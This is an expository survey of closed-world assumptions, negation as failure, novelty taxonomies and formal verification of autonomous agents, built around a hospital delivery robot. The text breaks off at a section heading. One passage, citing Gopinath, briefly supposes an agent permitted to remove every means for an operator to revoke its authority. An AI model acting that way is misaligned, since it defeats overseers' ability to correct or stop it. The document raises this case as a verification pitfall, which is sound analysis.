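# Closed-world assumptions and unanticipated novelty in open-world autonomous agents

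## What an agent takes for granted when it assumes a closed world

The closed-world assumption is the rule that a statement is false if an agent neither knows it nor can derive it. Researchers in databases and logic programming developed it in the 1970s, and many programs that choose actions for robots and vehicles now use it. Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, a statement stays undecided until the agent can prove it or its negation. The choice between them matters most when the agent works in an open world, a setting where objects, events or rules may appear that its designers did not represent.

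The example in this section is a delivery robot in a hospital with three corridors, c1, c2 and c3. A door joins c1 to c2, and a lift joins c2 to c3. The predicates at, open and blocked describe this world: at(c1) means the robot is in corridor c1, open(door) means the door is open, and blocked(c2) means something obstructs corridor c2. The robot's only action, move, takes it from one corridor to the next. To move, the robot must be in the first corridor, the door or lift between the two corridors must be open, and the next corridor must not be blocked. Afterwards the robot is in the new corridor and no longer in the old one. A ground atom is a predicate applied to named things, with no variables, and this world has eight: three for at, two for open and three for blocked.

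The robot's program is a BDI agent, so it has beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Its belief base is the set of statements it currently holds true. In AgentSpeak, a well-known language for such agents, the belief base is a set of ground atoms, and a plan applies only if its stated context follows from them (*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, 2011). Suppose the robot starts with the beliefs at(c1), open(door) and open(lift), and has to bring medicine to c3. It may hand the task to a planner, which takes the initial facts, the goal and a planning domain that declares the object types, predicates and actions. The planner returns a two-step plan to move from c1 to c2 and then from c2 to c3.

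Engineers who want a guarantee about the robot also need an environment model, a description of the outside world against which they verify the agent. One common verification method is model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution and tests a property on each. The environment model for the robot might let the door open and shut, and obstructions come and go, in any order. The property might be that the robot never starts a move into a corridor it believes to be blocked.

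The initial belief base contains nothing about blocked(c2), but the robot's first move requires that c2 not be blocked. Whether the robot ever leaves c1 depends on how it interprets the missing entry.

### Reiter's rule and the case that breaks it

The logician Raymond Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the assumption its formal statement. Let KB be a knowledge base, and write ¬p for "p is false". Under the closed-world assumption a reasoner works from the larger set

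KB ∪ {¬p : p is a ground atom that KB does not entail}.

The closed-world assumption adds five statements to the robot's knowledge: it is not in c2, it is not in c3, and none of the three corridors is blocked. The preconditions of the first move now hold, and the robot sets off. Under the open-world assumption, the planner cannot show that c2 is clear, so the robot stays in c1 until someone supplies that fact. Reiter gave a similar example with four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. In ordinary first-order logic, a query for the teachers who do not teach student B returns nobody, because the facts record only who does teach whom. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns the two teachers with no entry for B, as anyone reading the table would expect.

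Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". He thought that most applications warrant this, and it is hard to disagree about his other example, an airline database, because the airline decides which flights exist and a flight missing from its records does not run. The robot's beliefs, however, come from sensors and messages, and a bed that a porter left in c2 a minute ago is there even if no sensor has detected it.

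The rule can also make a consistent knowledge base inconsistent. Suppose the maintenance office reports that cleaners have blocked c2 or c3, without saying which. The knowledge base now contains "blocked(c2) or blocked(c3)" but entails neither half, so the rule adds both ¬blocked(c2) and ¬blocked(c3). Together these contradict the report, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, including that the robot is in two corridors at once. Reiter gave this case in abstract form, as "A or B", and stated that the closed-world assumption introduces no contradiction if every clause in a consistent knowledge base has at most one positive atom (a Horn clause, roughly "if these things hold, then that holds").

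A belief base made of plain facts meets the condition, so most agents never run into the problem. But they avoid it only because they cannot store the report "c2 or c3". The programmer must either discard the report, leaving the agent without a warning, or record both corridors as blocked, which rules out a route that may be open.

### Failing to prove a statement

Programs rarely write out the extra negations. They obtain them by search, inferring "not p" if every possible proof of p fails, a rule that Clark (1978) analysed in *Negation as Failure*. To test "not blocked(c2)", the interpreter separately tries to prove blocked(c2). It looks for a matching fact, then for any rule whose conclusion matches, and tries to prove that rule's conditions in turn. The test succeeds if every branch of this search fails, and fails if any branch finds a proof.

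Clark justified the rule by reading the program as a set of complete definitions, so that each "if" becomes "if and only if". If blocked(c1) is the only recorded obstruction, the completed program means that a corridor is blocked if and only if it is c1. If c1 and c2 are different corridors, it follows by ordinary logic that c2 is clear.

Negation as failure and Reiter's assumption usually agree, but they can give different results. Suppose queues of beds spill from one corridor into the other, and the programmer writes that c2 is blocked if c3 is, and that c3 is blocked if c2 is. With no other facts about obstructions, there is no proof of blocked(c2), so Reiter's assumption makes it false. The interpreter goes from c2 to c3 and back again without ever halting, so it concludes nothing. Clark's reading doesn't justify a conclusion about c2 either, because it establishes only that both corridors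 are blocked or both are clear. A textbook section, *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, makes the same point with the single rule "p if p".

When an interpreter derives "not p" because it failed to prove p, the result can be read in two ways. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017), in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*, recount that the logic programming language Prolog had this rule by 1975, before anyone had a logical account that made it sound. Such an account was needed because Horn clauses alone never entail a negative statement. Clark's account assumes that the program is complete on the matter, so a failed proof of p shows that p is false. The other reads "not p" as "the agent does not know that p". Denecker and colleagues point out that two programmers can run the same program, get the same output, and still disagree about what the program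 means.

The disagreement matters in practice for the robot. A plan with the condition "not blocked(c2)" can mean either "go if the corridor is clear" or "go if no obstruction is on record". With imperfect sensors, only the second accurately describes what the robot has checked. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) defines an agent's beliefs as information that may be incomplete or incorrect, and *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) likewise allows them to be partial or wrong. So the standard definition of a BDI agent does not assume the complete information that would justify treating a statement as false because the agent cannot prove it. Some languages add strong negation, an explicit belief that a statement is false, so that a programmer can distinguish "the corridor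 is clear" from "no obstruction is on record".

The robot's conclusion is provisional, but correcting it depends on a sensor reporting the bed. When the report arrives, blocked(c2) enters the belief base and "not blocked(c2)" no longer succeeds.

Planners make the same assumption by default. In *PDDL* (1998), the manual for the Planning Domain Definition Language, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues specified that any fact missing from the initial conditions is false unless the domain declares the option `:open-world`. Another option, `:true-negation`, replaces negation as failure with the negation of ordinary logic. They did not encourage using it alongside rules that derive one fact from others, because it is hard to understand how those rules then interact with actions. The default has lasted, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), on verifiable robots, describes the usual symbolic state as the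 set of true facts, with every absent fact false. It adds that a fixed map of a building is closed-world only when a program treats the map's contents as complete.

How dangerous the default is depends on which predicate the designer chooses. If a corridor has no entry under *blocked*, the robot assumes it is not blocked and drives forward. Had the designer used *clear* instead, the same missing entry would have held the robot back. The same logic already makes the robot wait at doors, because it treats a door with no entry under *open* as shut.

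### Facts, objects and vocabulary

An agent that makes the closed-world assumption about facts normally makes two other assumptions, and any of the three can fail while the others hold.

| Closure | What the agent assumes | How the hospital can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Any unlisted fact is false | A bed stands in c2 and no sensor has reported it |
| Objects | The named objects are all there are, and different names mean different objects | Builders open a fourth corridor |
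| Vocabulary | No other predicates, actions or events exist | The floor of c2 is wet |

The closure of objects has two parts, and *Logic and Databases*, by Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas, illustrates both with one query. A database lists Jean and Paul as full professors, André as an associate professor and Pierre as an assistant professor. Asked who is not a full professor, the system should answer André and Pierre. To do so, it must first assume that these four are the only people there are (the domain closure assumption) and that Pierre is not Jean or Paul under another name (the unique name assumption). It can then use the closed-world assumption to conclude that André and Pierre are not full professors, because no entry lists them as such.

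For the robot, domain closure is the formula

∀x (x = c1 ∨ x = c2 ∨ x = c3 ∨ x = door ∨ x = lift),

and its use is that "every corridor is clear" shrinks to three look-ups. Unique names add that c1 ≠ c2, and so on for each pair. If the hospital's messages call c2 "the pharmacy corridor" and the robot takes that for a separate place, an obstruction reported under one name leaves the other free.

An agent can stop assuming that it knows all the facts and still assume that it knows all the objects. Soutchanski (2026) observes in *Automated Planning with Incomplete Open World Models* that conformant planning, in which the planner must find a plan that works without knowing all the initial facts, still assumes a finite list of named objects. PDDL has this assumption, called domain closure, built in, so declaring :open-world in a domain removes only the assumption about facts. Soutchanski drops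 both assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, a truck holds a particular box and perhaps others, there may be other, unnamed trucks and boxes, and the goal is to have that box at the truck's location. Unloading the box achieves the goal in every world that fits the description, so a planner does not always need to know what else exists to find a plan.

The database lists omit the assumption that the vocabulary is closed. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, names only the same three assumptions as Gallaire and colleagues, perhaps because a person querying a database takes its tables as given. The assumption is more explicit in planning. A PDDL domain, according to Ghallab and colleagues, expresses "what predicates there are, what actions are possible". Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, list the limits of the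 situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions, including that other agents perform no unknown or unobserved actions and that there are "no unnamed events". They add a completeness assumption about effects, which is that an action changes a fact only under the conditions the designer wrote down.

In the hospital domain, `move` is the only action that changes anything, so the planner predicts that a door that is open at planning time will still be open when the robot arrives. The domain has no action for a porter shutting the door, though the robot can at least store the fact that it is shut. The robot can't store the fact that a floor is wet, because no combination of the eight atoms represents it. The `:open-world` option doesn't help, because it only leaves existing atoms undecided.

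In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), a robot starts with known objects, a set of predicates and a list of action effects. The paper acknowledges that in open settings "critical information is inevitably missing", such as the locations of objects, their attributes, and an action's effects on particular objects.

### Why designers accept the assumption

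One reason to assume a closed world is that it shortens the description an agent needs. Reiter noted that negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, and his small table of teachers has four positive entries and eight negative. For a robot in a hospital with 200 corridors, one entry gives its position, and a full description would need another 199 for the corridors it is not in. Actions add to the length, because a full description must also include what each action leaves unchanged. Brachman and Levesque put the number of such statements at about twice the number of actions times the number of changeable predicates, so a domain with 50 actions and 200 such predicates would need about 20,000. They replace these with one axiom per predicate by assuming that the listed effects of actions are complete. A closed world also leaves users less to specify. In the example from *Complete Knowledge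 Assumption*, a user describing an electrical circuit names only the switches that are up and the breakers that are broken, and the program infers the rest.

The closed-world assumption also makes inference easier. Reiter showed that a reasoner never has to compute the set of added negations. For queries without quantifiers, over a knowledge base that stays consistent under the assumption, "and", "or" and "not" become intersection, union and difference on sets of positive answers. To find the corridors that are not blocked, the robot takes the list of corridors and removes the blocked ones. Inference is much harder in an open world. Soutchanski notes that, once unnamed objects are possible, no algorithm can decide in general whether an arbitrary first-order formula follows from the initial description, even when that description is empty. The paper's planner therefore restricts the form of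 preconditions and fixes a maximum plan length.

A closed world also helps with checking, because it has a finite number of states. The lecture slides *Classical Planning Problems and PDDL* (2019) explain that with known predicates and known objects, a program can list every ground atom, and each way of marking the atoms true or false is a distinct state. The number of states is enormous in realistic problems. The robot's eight atoms give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which 96 put it in exactly one corridor. A new predicate for wet floors would add three atoms and raise the 96 to 768, which gives designers a reason to leave things out.

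A finite space makes an exhaustive check possible. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) uses BDI agents partly because a tool called AJPF can run through every execution of a program in the agent language Gwendolen, using the same code that the robot will run in operation. Dennis and colleagues keep the environment model as permissive as they can by working out from the agent's program which perceptions it can receive and having the model checker try every combination of them. The result holds even if the door opens and shuts at random and the beds come and go. This removes nearly every assumption about how the listed perceptions vary, but the list contains only what the programmer wrote into the program, so none of the combinations includes the wet floor.

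Dennis and colleagues preferred such a crude model because a detailed one contains assumptions about the real world deep inside executable code, where they "may not be explicit to end users, or even to the modellers".

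## Listing an agent's assumptions and sorting the ways they can fail

Designers can bring buried assumptions into the open by going through the agent's model one part at a time and writing down, beside each thing it contains, what it leaves out. The parts to cover are object types, predicates, action effects, events, the behaviour of other agents, and the meanings of sensor readings. For the delivery robot the inventory might look like this:

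| Part of the model | What it contains | What that excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Object types | Corridors, a door, a lift | Ramps, other robots |
| Predicates | at, open, blocked | Wet floors, crowds |
| Action effects | move puts the robot in the next corridor and changes nothing else | Wheels that slip, a battery that runs down |
| Events | None | A door that closes after the planner has finished |
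| Other agents | None; a person in the way is an obstruction | A visitor who holds the lift |
| Sensor meanings | A laser echo from the doorway means the door is shut, and no echo means it is open | A glass door that returns no echo |

A designer can complete the middle column because the model is finite, but the right-hand column can only hold examples, and how many depends on what the designer can imagine. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) can help the designer think of more. It defines thirty changes to the workings of a world described in a language much like PDDL. All but two add or remove something, such as a type, a precondition, an effect or an event's trigger. A designer going down the list would ask, for instance, what happens if the move action gains a precondition because the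 hospital starts locking the door to anyone without a badge.

The list doesn't help with the last row of the table, because the language can't describe what an agent can observe. Yet wrong assumptions about what sensor readings mean can stop a robot altogether. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an underwater robot whose simulator treated any change in perception as a real change in the state of the world. In the sea, effectively the same state can produce many different readings. Software built on the simulator's assumption tends to report discrepancies constantly and replan endlessly, while the robot freezes, drifts off course or loses contact with its users. The developers fixed this by grouping readings into bounding boxes before passing them to the planner.

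### Failures the model can state and failures it cannot

Suppose the hospital normally holds the door open, and the designer has declared in the domain that it is always open. One morning it is shut. This is an assumption violation, an event that the model can express but rules out. The planner predicted the atoms at(c1), open(door) and open(lift), but the sensors support only at(c1) and open(lift). The missing atom, open(door), identifies the problem. The robot can then wait or report the shut door, provided the designer's declaration no longer overrides the sensor.

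Now suppose the door is open and cleaners have just mopped c2. The wet floor is an out-of-vocabulary novelty, a change that the model has no terms to express, and it can affect the robot's data in several ways. If the wheels spin and the robot stays in place, the planner predicted at(c2) but the sensors report at(c1). As with the door, one atom differs, but it shows only that the move failed. The model can explain a failed move only by a closed door or a blocked corridor, and the sensor readings contradict both. If the robot instead slides into c2 and arrives late, the predicted and observed atoms are identical, because no predicate records how long a move takes.

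A mismatch therefore does not show which kind of failure has occurred. A better test is to drop the suspected assumption and check whether the remaining terms can describe what happened. The answer may differ between parts of an incident. For example, the robot has a term for a shut door but none for a porter shutting it.

Novelty is hardest to notice when the agent fits a new thing into an old category. A floor-cleaning machine stops in c2, and the robot's detector, which reports any solid object as an obstruction, adds blocked(c2). The belief is true, and nothing in the data looks odd. But the robot treats the machine like an abandoned bed and calls a porter, although the machine will drive away in a minute. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent example of an image classifier that assigns a new disease in a medical image to one of its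 existing classes. Such cases belong with out-of-vocabulary novelty because the missing term causes the error, even though the agent always has an answer.

### Theories of what can change

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) starts with the environment rather than the agent. An environment consists of a setting in space and time, structures (objects and the contents of agents' minds), processes that alter the structures, and constraints on what can occur. Each of these can change. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle designed for use near the surface in a coastal area. In a new region it may run into stronger currents (a change to the setting), unfamiliar kelp that fouls its propellers (structures), or chemical reactions near a volcanic vent that degrade its batteries (processes). A wet floor changes the setting, since Langley counts traction among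 the attributes that vary with place and time. Langley also keeps the description of the environment separate from the agent's own model, which may use another notation, so the theory can describe a wet floor even though the robot cannot.

A catalogue of changes has a limit, however. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, argue that a set of defined worlds, together with any enumerable set of transformations between them, is itself a closed world. They therefore define novelty by a test on a given situation, with no procedure for producing new ones. A theory of novelty for a particular task specifies the following elements:

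- a space of world states, w;
- a perceptual operator P, which turns a world state into the observation x = P(w), usually with some loss;
- a recognition function f, which takes the observation and the agent's internal state to a new internal state and an action;
- the experience E, which is every world state the agent has met so far, whether or not it remembers them;
- measures of dissimilarity, D, between two states, each with a threshold δ;
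- measures of regret, which compare the result of the agent's action with that of the best action.

A new world state v is a world novelty if

min over w in E of D_world(w, v) > δ_world,

that is, if even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from it by more than the threshold. Observation novelty uses the same test on what the agent would perceive. Agent novelty occurs when f can match the observation to no internal state, or matches it to one reserved for novelty. The measures depend on the task and may ignore differences that do not matter to it. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) keeps that freedom while merging the spaces for the world, the observations and the agent into one.

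The mopped corridor can fall into several of these classes. If wet and dry floors give the robot the same readings, the novelty is imperceptible. If a camera picks up the glare but the program classifies the image as "clear corridor", the novelty is ignored. The cleaning machine that the robot took for an obstruction is also an ignored novelty. A smeared lens in a familiar dry corridor may produce a faux novelty, in which only the observation is new. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that in general only an oracle, with access to the full experience and the true measure, can identify a world novelty. Their definition is therefore more useful to someone evaluating the robot than to the robot itself.

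Regret shows which false assumptions matter. Boult and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent simulated each possible push one step ahead and chose the better one. When they changed gravity or the length of the pole without updating the agent's simulation, the agent did as well as before over a wide range of values. Its performance fell when they added a sideways force on the cart that the simulation left out, and it fell further with a larger force. A designer could rank the assumptions in an inventory the same way, by making each one false in simulation and measuring how much performance falls.

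Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, describe an agent that encounters a missile with a range of 51 km when its model sets the maximum at 50 km. They consider this technically novel but probably harmless, and suggest that it might be a "nuisance novelty". Boult and colleagues reserve that term for cases where regret measured on the whole world and regret measured on the observations disagree. They call a novelty that causes little regret "managed", which seems a better fit. In the terms used here, the missile's range is an assumption violation, because a model that can represent a range of 50 km can also represent one of 51 km.

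Molineaux and colleagues object that defining novelty by experience makes agents hard to compare, because two agents can face the same novelty only if their past experience is identical. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has seen. Their R-transformations, the thirty changes already mentioned, alter how the world works. Their T-transformations alter the generator that produces scenarios, including the starting conditions and the scoring. Adding a predicate for wet floors and a rule that the robot cannot move on them is an R-transformation. Placing beds in c2 more often is a T-transformation, and the robot already has the terms to describe it. This approach makes tests fairer because every agent gets the same change. It can generate infinitely many novelties, but all use the same kinds of parts, so the objection from Boult and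 colleagues still applies.

### The eight types of novelty used in SAIL-ON

SAIL-ON, a programme on novelty that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, needed a common list for its research teams. Holder and colleagues give the final version, with examples from chess:

| Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that have no goals | The board gains columns |
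| Agents | Entities that have goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Static relations between several entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing a piece also costs the agent one of its own |
| Environment | Elements that do not depend on particular entities | Every three turns, all pieces shift forward one square |
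| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| Events | Series of changes that agents do not each cause directly | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The list changed during the programme. Langley worked from nine types in 2019, and Doctor and colleagues list "Rules" where the final version has "Environment". Users of the list called it a hierarchy, but Molineaux and colleagues explain that no ranking between the types is required or expected. Chadwick and colleagues add that some novelties fit more than one type and that the list may not cover every novelty.

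Molineaux and colleagues wrote a formal test for each type, which removes some of the ambiguity. For example, a fourth corridor fails their test for Objects because it is a new instance of an object type the robot already has. But they acknowledge that how a designer writes the domain can change a novelty's type. Suppose the robot can move only on dry floors. The change passes the test for Objects if the designer makes wetness a property of each corridor, and the test for Environment if the designer uses a single value for the whole building.

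Knowing a change's type also tells us little about whether an agent can represent it. A chess program that stores the board as an eight-by-eight grid can represent rooks and bishops on each other's squares, so that change only violates an assumption about how games start. But the program can't represent a piece on a ninth column, because the grid has no cell for it. SAIL-ON's description, as Doctor and colleagues report it, covers both changes under violations of "implicit or explicit assumptions", but the program needs a new starting position for the first and a new data structure for the second.

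### Knowing that something has no name

Logicians and economists distinguish unawareness from uncertainty. A robot with no term for wet floors is unaware that a floor could be wet, while a robot that has the term but doesn't know whether the floor is wet is uncertain. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) represents the difference with partial descriptions of the world, which more detailed ones refine. Roughly, an agent is aware of an event if it can divide every possibility it is aware of into cases where the event occurs and cases where it doesn't. The delivery robot is aware of the possibility that c2 is clear, but it cannot divide that possibility into "clear and wet" and "clear and dry".

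*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo) extended a later version of this logic. Agent i implicitly knows a sentence (K_i) if the sentence is true in every state that i considers possible, and explicitly knows it (X_i) if i is also aware of it (A_i). The robot implicitly knows that c2 is wet or not wet, since that is true in every state, but does not explicitly know it.

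Halpern and Rêgo added the means to quantify over sentences, which gives the formula

X_i(∃x ¬A_i x).

It means that agent i explicitly knows there is some sentence of which it is unaware. Their example is a physician who refers a patient to a cancer specialist, knowing that the specialist is aware of something useful but not knowing what it is. The formula ∃x X_i(¬A_i x) is much stronger, because it requires a particular sentence that the agent knows it is unaware of. That is impossible on the usual assumption that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of all the basic propositions in that sentence.

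So an agent can represent the existence of something it cannot name, but Halpern and Rêgo (2009) pointed out in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* that in the original logic, under standard assumptions, it could never be uncertain whether it was aware of everything. Every possible world had the same language, and the agent was aware of the same sentences in all the worlds it considered possible, so it was aware of everything either in all of those worlds or in none of them. Halpern and Rêgo solved the problem by letting the language differ from world to world. The robot can then consider two worlds possible, one with only its own three predicates and another with a fourth, q. To the robot, q is just a label, though the robot may have partial information about it, for instance that the cleaners know something the robot has no term for. Halpern and Rêgo leave open how an agent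 turns such a label into a word it can use.

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, obtains a more negative result in a simpler model. Let Ω be the set of all states and K(E) the set of states in which the agent knows that event E occurs. Rathke assumes that knowledge is true, so K(E) ⊆ E, and that if E ⊆ F then K(E) ⊆ K(F). The set ¬K(Ω), everything outside K(Ω), represents what the agent lacks. The first assumption places K(¬K(Ω)) inside ¬K(Ω), and the second places it inside K(Ω). These sets do not overlap, so K(¬K(Ω)) is empty, which means the agent never knows that it lacks something. Rathke adds that K(¬K(Ω)) is empty whether or not anything is missing, so the agent cannot tell the two cases apart by introspection. Learning about a new event shows the agent that its earlier knowledge was incomplete, but the same proof also applies to its updated knowledge.

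The physician example does not contradict this, because Halpern and Rêgo give their agents a separate awareness operator and sentences about what it covers, and Rathke's agent has neither. A robot's designer can likewise supply a belief such as unexplained(c2), which the program adds when a move fails and neither a closed door nor an obstruction explains the failure. The robot can then slow down or call for help, although the planner still cannot predict what will happen on the next attempt.

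### Whether a richer vocabulary solves the problem

A hazard like the wet floor, which a designer can foresee and a sensor can detect, is a problem only because the designer chose too few predicates. If the robot has a predicate for wet floors, a sensor that sets it and a rule for how it affects the move action, it can treat a wet floor much as it treats a shut door.

But the predicate is little use without the sensor and the rule. If the designer adds wet(c2) and nothing ever reports it, the closed-world assumption makes it false, so a robot that had no belief about the floor now believes that it is dry. Similarly, a general-purpose predicate such as condition(c2, x) lets the robot store any word as x, such as "wet" or "icy", but the planner can use only the words for which someone has written a rule. Rathke's argument implies that the robot cannot know that its list of rules is complete,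 however long the list becomes.

Finer distinctions can also make an agent perform worse. The underwater robot had trouble because it treated too many differences between readings as differences in the world. It worked in open water only after its developers removed some of those distinctions.

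## What a proof about an agent still covers when its environment model is wrong

A proof about an agent relies on assumptions about the world outside the agent, so it shows only that the agent satisfies a property P in every run that satisfies the environment assumption A. A model checker can establish this by checking every run that the agent's program and the environment model together allow. It either confirms that all of them satisfy P or returns a counterexample, which is a run that doesn't.

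A theorem that an agent satisfies property P under environment assumptions A covers only runs that satisfy A. If a run breaks A, the theorem remains true but doesn't imply anything about whether P holds in that run.

In *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet state both the properties they verify for a pylon-inspection drone and the assumptions those properties depend on. One property is that the drone is at its landing location whenever its altitude is zero. One assumption is that its altitude falls to zero only when it executes its landing action. A drone that falls after a motor failure breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover that crash, the case its operator would worry about most. Dinh and Holvoet derived some assumptions from their knowledge of the application and others from counterexamples. This is practical,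 but it means that some assumptions are there because the proof failed without them, and someone still has to check that they hold in the real world.

The assumptions must also be consistent with one another. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, points out that contradictory assumptions make every property provable, and that the contradiction may be indirect. For example, one assumption might be that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, while a rule elsewhere lets the agent remove every means of revoking it. No run of the agent can satisfy contradictory assumptions, so a proof that relies on them is formally valid but doesn't cover any run.

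### Two runs of the delivery robot

Suppose the hospital robot has to go from c1 to c2 through an automatic door, which starts shut. The environment model has four events: door_opens, door_shuts, departs (the robot leaves c1) and arrives (it reaches c2). The door's controller reports the first two correctly, and the robot's program lets it depart only while the door is open. The assumption and the property are:

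- A: once the door has opened, it does not shut before the robot arrives.
- P: the door never shuts while the robot is on its way from c1 to c2.

The proof is short. The robot departs only after door_opens, and by A, door_shuts can't come between that and arrives.

In the first run, a porter releases the door by hand while the robot is passing through:

door_opens, departs, door_shuts

P is false in this run, but so is A, so the theorem still holds. A monitor, a program that compares events with the model while the robot works, can detect that A is false. After door_opens and departs, A permits only arrives, so door_shuts raises an alarm, but only as the door closes on the robot. For this reason, Gopinath treats detection and prevention as separate obligations, and adds that periodic monitoring can't protect an assumption that may fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action.

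In the second run, cleaners mop c2 just after the robot sets off. The robot reaches c2, skids and hits a bed. Mopping and collisions have no symbols in the model, so the monitor receives

door_opens, departs, arrives

which is a legal trace. A holds, and so does P, because the door stayed open throughout. The theorem applies to this run and its conclusion is true, but the robot has still hit a bed. The engineers chose P because they took the door to be the only danger on the route, and they didn't include that belief in A.

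Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is about a model, from an operational guarantee, which is about the real system in its real surroundings. An assumption connects the two:

(the model satisfies the abstract guarantee) ∧ (the assumption holds) ⇒ (the real system satisfies the operational guarantee).

The assumption here relates the model to the world, so it has to cover more than the door. For the robot, it would include something like "nothing outside these four events affects whether the trip is safe", which is false in the second run. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. They concluded that researchers rarely state assumptions in a precise and testable form, and often underspecify those about sensing and perception.

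Gopinath recommends that a monitor sort the conditions it checks into established, violated and unknown, and count a condition as unknown when its evidence is missing or stale. That would help if the door's controller stopped reporting, but not with the wet floor, because the monitor has no condition about floors to mark as unknown. The same limit applies to agents built on language models. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) excludes from its assurance claim any change in the world that the monitor's interface cannot observe.

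### Using one model for the proof and the monitor

*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) generates both the model checker's environment model and the run-time monitor from a single description of the permitted events. The researchers tested this on a cruise-control agent that perceives whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, and whether the driver is braking or accelerating. They assumed that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe, which reduced the number of states the model checker explored from 4,906 to 1,677. They then changed the program so that the agent could not override the driver. The property they were checking, roughly that the car always eventually believes it is safe or is braking, was now true under the assumptions and false without them. In simulation,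 a driver could crash the car by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor logged a violation as soon as the driver did so.

The method can therefore catch a listed event that occurs when the model forbids it, although Ferrando and colleagues note that not every violation is dangerous. It can also catch the absence of an expected event. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), a simulated Mars rover tried to raise its mast and failed. The model required the rover to believe next that the mast was open, so the monitor reported an error when the rover took its next action instead. It would have reported the same error whatever had jammed the mast, including something nobody had thought of. But the monitor checks only events built from the designer's initial list of the agent's beliefs and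 actions. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the real system is meeting expectations as long as the monitor finds no violation. The hospital's second run is a counterexample unless "expectations" means only those that the designer can express with that list.

### Verifying what the agent chooses

Another approach is to stop trying to prove what happens in the world. Dennis and colleagues replace the usual safety property, □¬bad, with □B¬bad. The box means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes", so the property concerns the agent's beliefs about danger and not the danger itself. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give a matching rule for intentions:

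B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. An example is the delivery robot's original property, that it never starts a move into a corridor it believes is blocked.

Such a guarantee still holds when the model of the world is wrong because it depends on hardly any of that model. The model checker tries every combination of the listed perceptions, so A reduces to the assumption that the robot's inputs come from that list. Both hospital runs satisfy this assumption, so the guarantee applies to them. It held in both, since the robot never departed for a corridor it believed to be blocked, whatever the porter and the cleaners did.

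Fisher and colleagues also defend the approach by comparing it to how we judge people. We consider someone's behaviour safe if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could. In aircraft certification, a safety argument usually assumes that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but engineers can examine an agent's program and prove that the agent will try. After an accident, they can also distinguish an agent that knew of the danger from one whose beliefs were inaccurate.

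Their satellite example shows what the approach gives up. The satellite has to stay on a path, but in an unrestricted environment nobody can prove that it always believes it is on the path, because something may knock it off. They can prove that if the satellite believes it has left the path, it forms an intention to return. Whether it notices that it has left depends on its sensors and needs separate evidence. The weaker goal was still useful, because failed attempts to prove that the satellite would eventually reach its path under suitable conditions exposed several bugs, including one in which it tried to move to two places at once.

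The guarantee covers neither false beliefs nor missing ones. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this by separating whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from whether those beliefs are accurate, and they address only the first question. The division is reasonable, but choosing correctly given one's beliefs can become easier as those beliefs become less accurate. If an engineer disconnects the sensor that reports obstructions, the robot never believes that any corridor is blocked, so it always satisfies the rule "never depart for a corridor you believe to be blocked", even though it will drive into any bed in its way.

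Dennis and colleagues explain □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula literally states a stronger condition, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. A robot with no information about c2 meets the first condition but not the second. Under the closed-world assumption, the two conditions coincide, and the uninformed robot meets both. Their property language applies the belief operator only to ground atoms, so an engineer who writes the property with the atom bad can check only that the agent doesn't believe it. Anyone who reads "verified never to choose what it believes unsafe" should therefore ask what would have made the agent believe something was unsafe.

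### Whether weaker assumptions solve the problem

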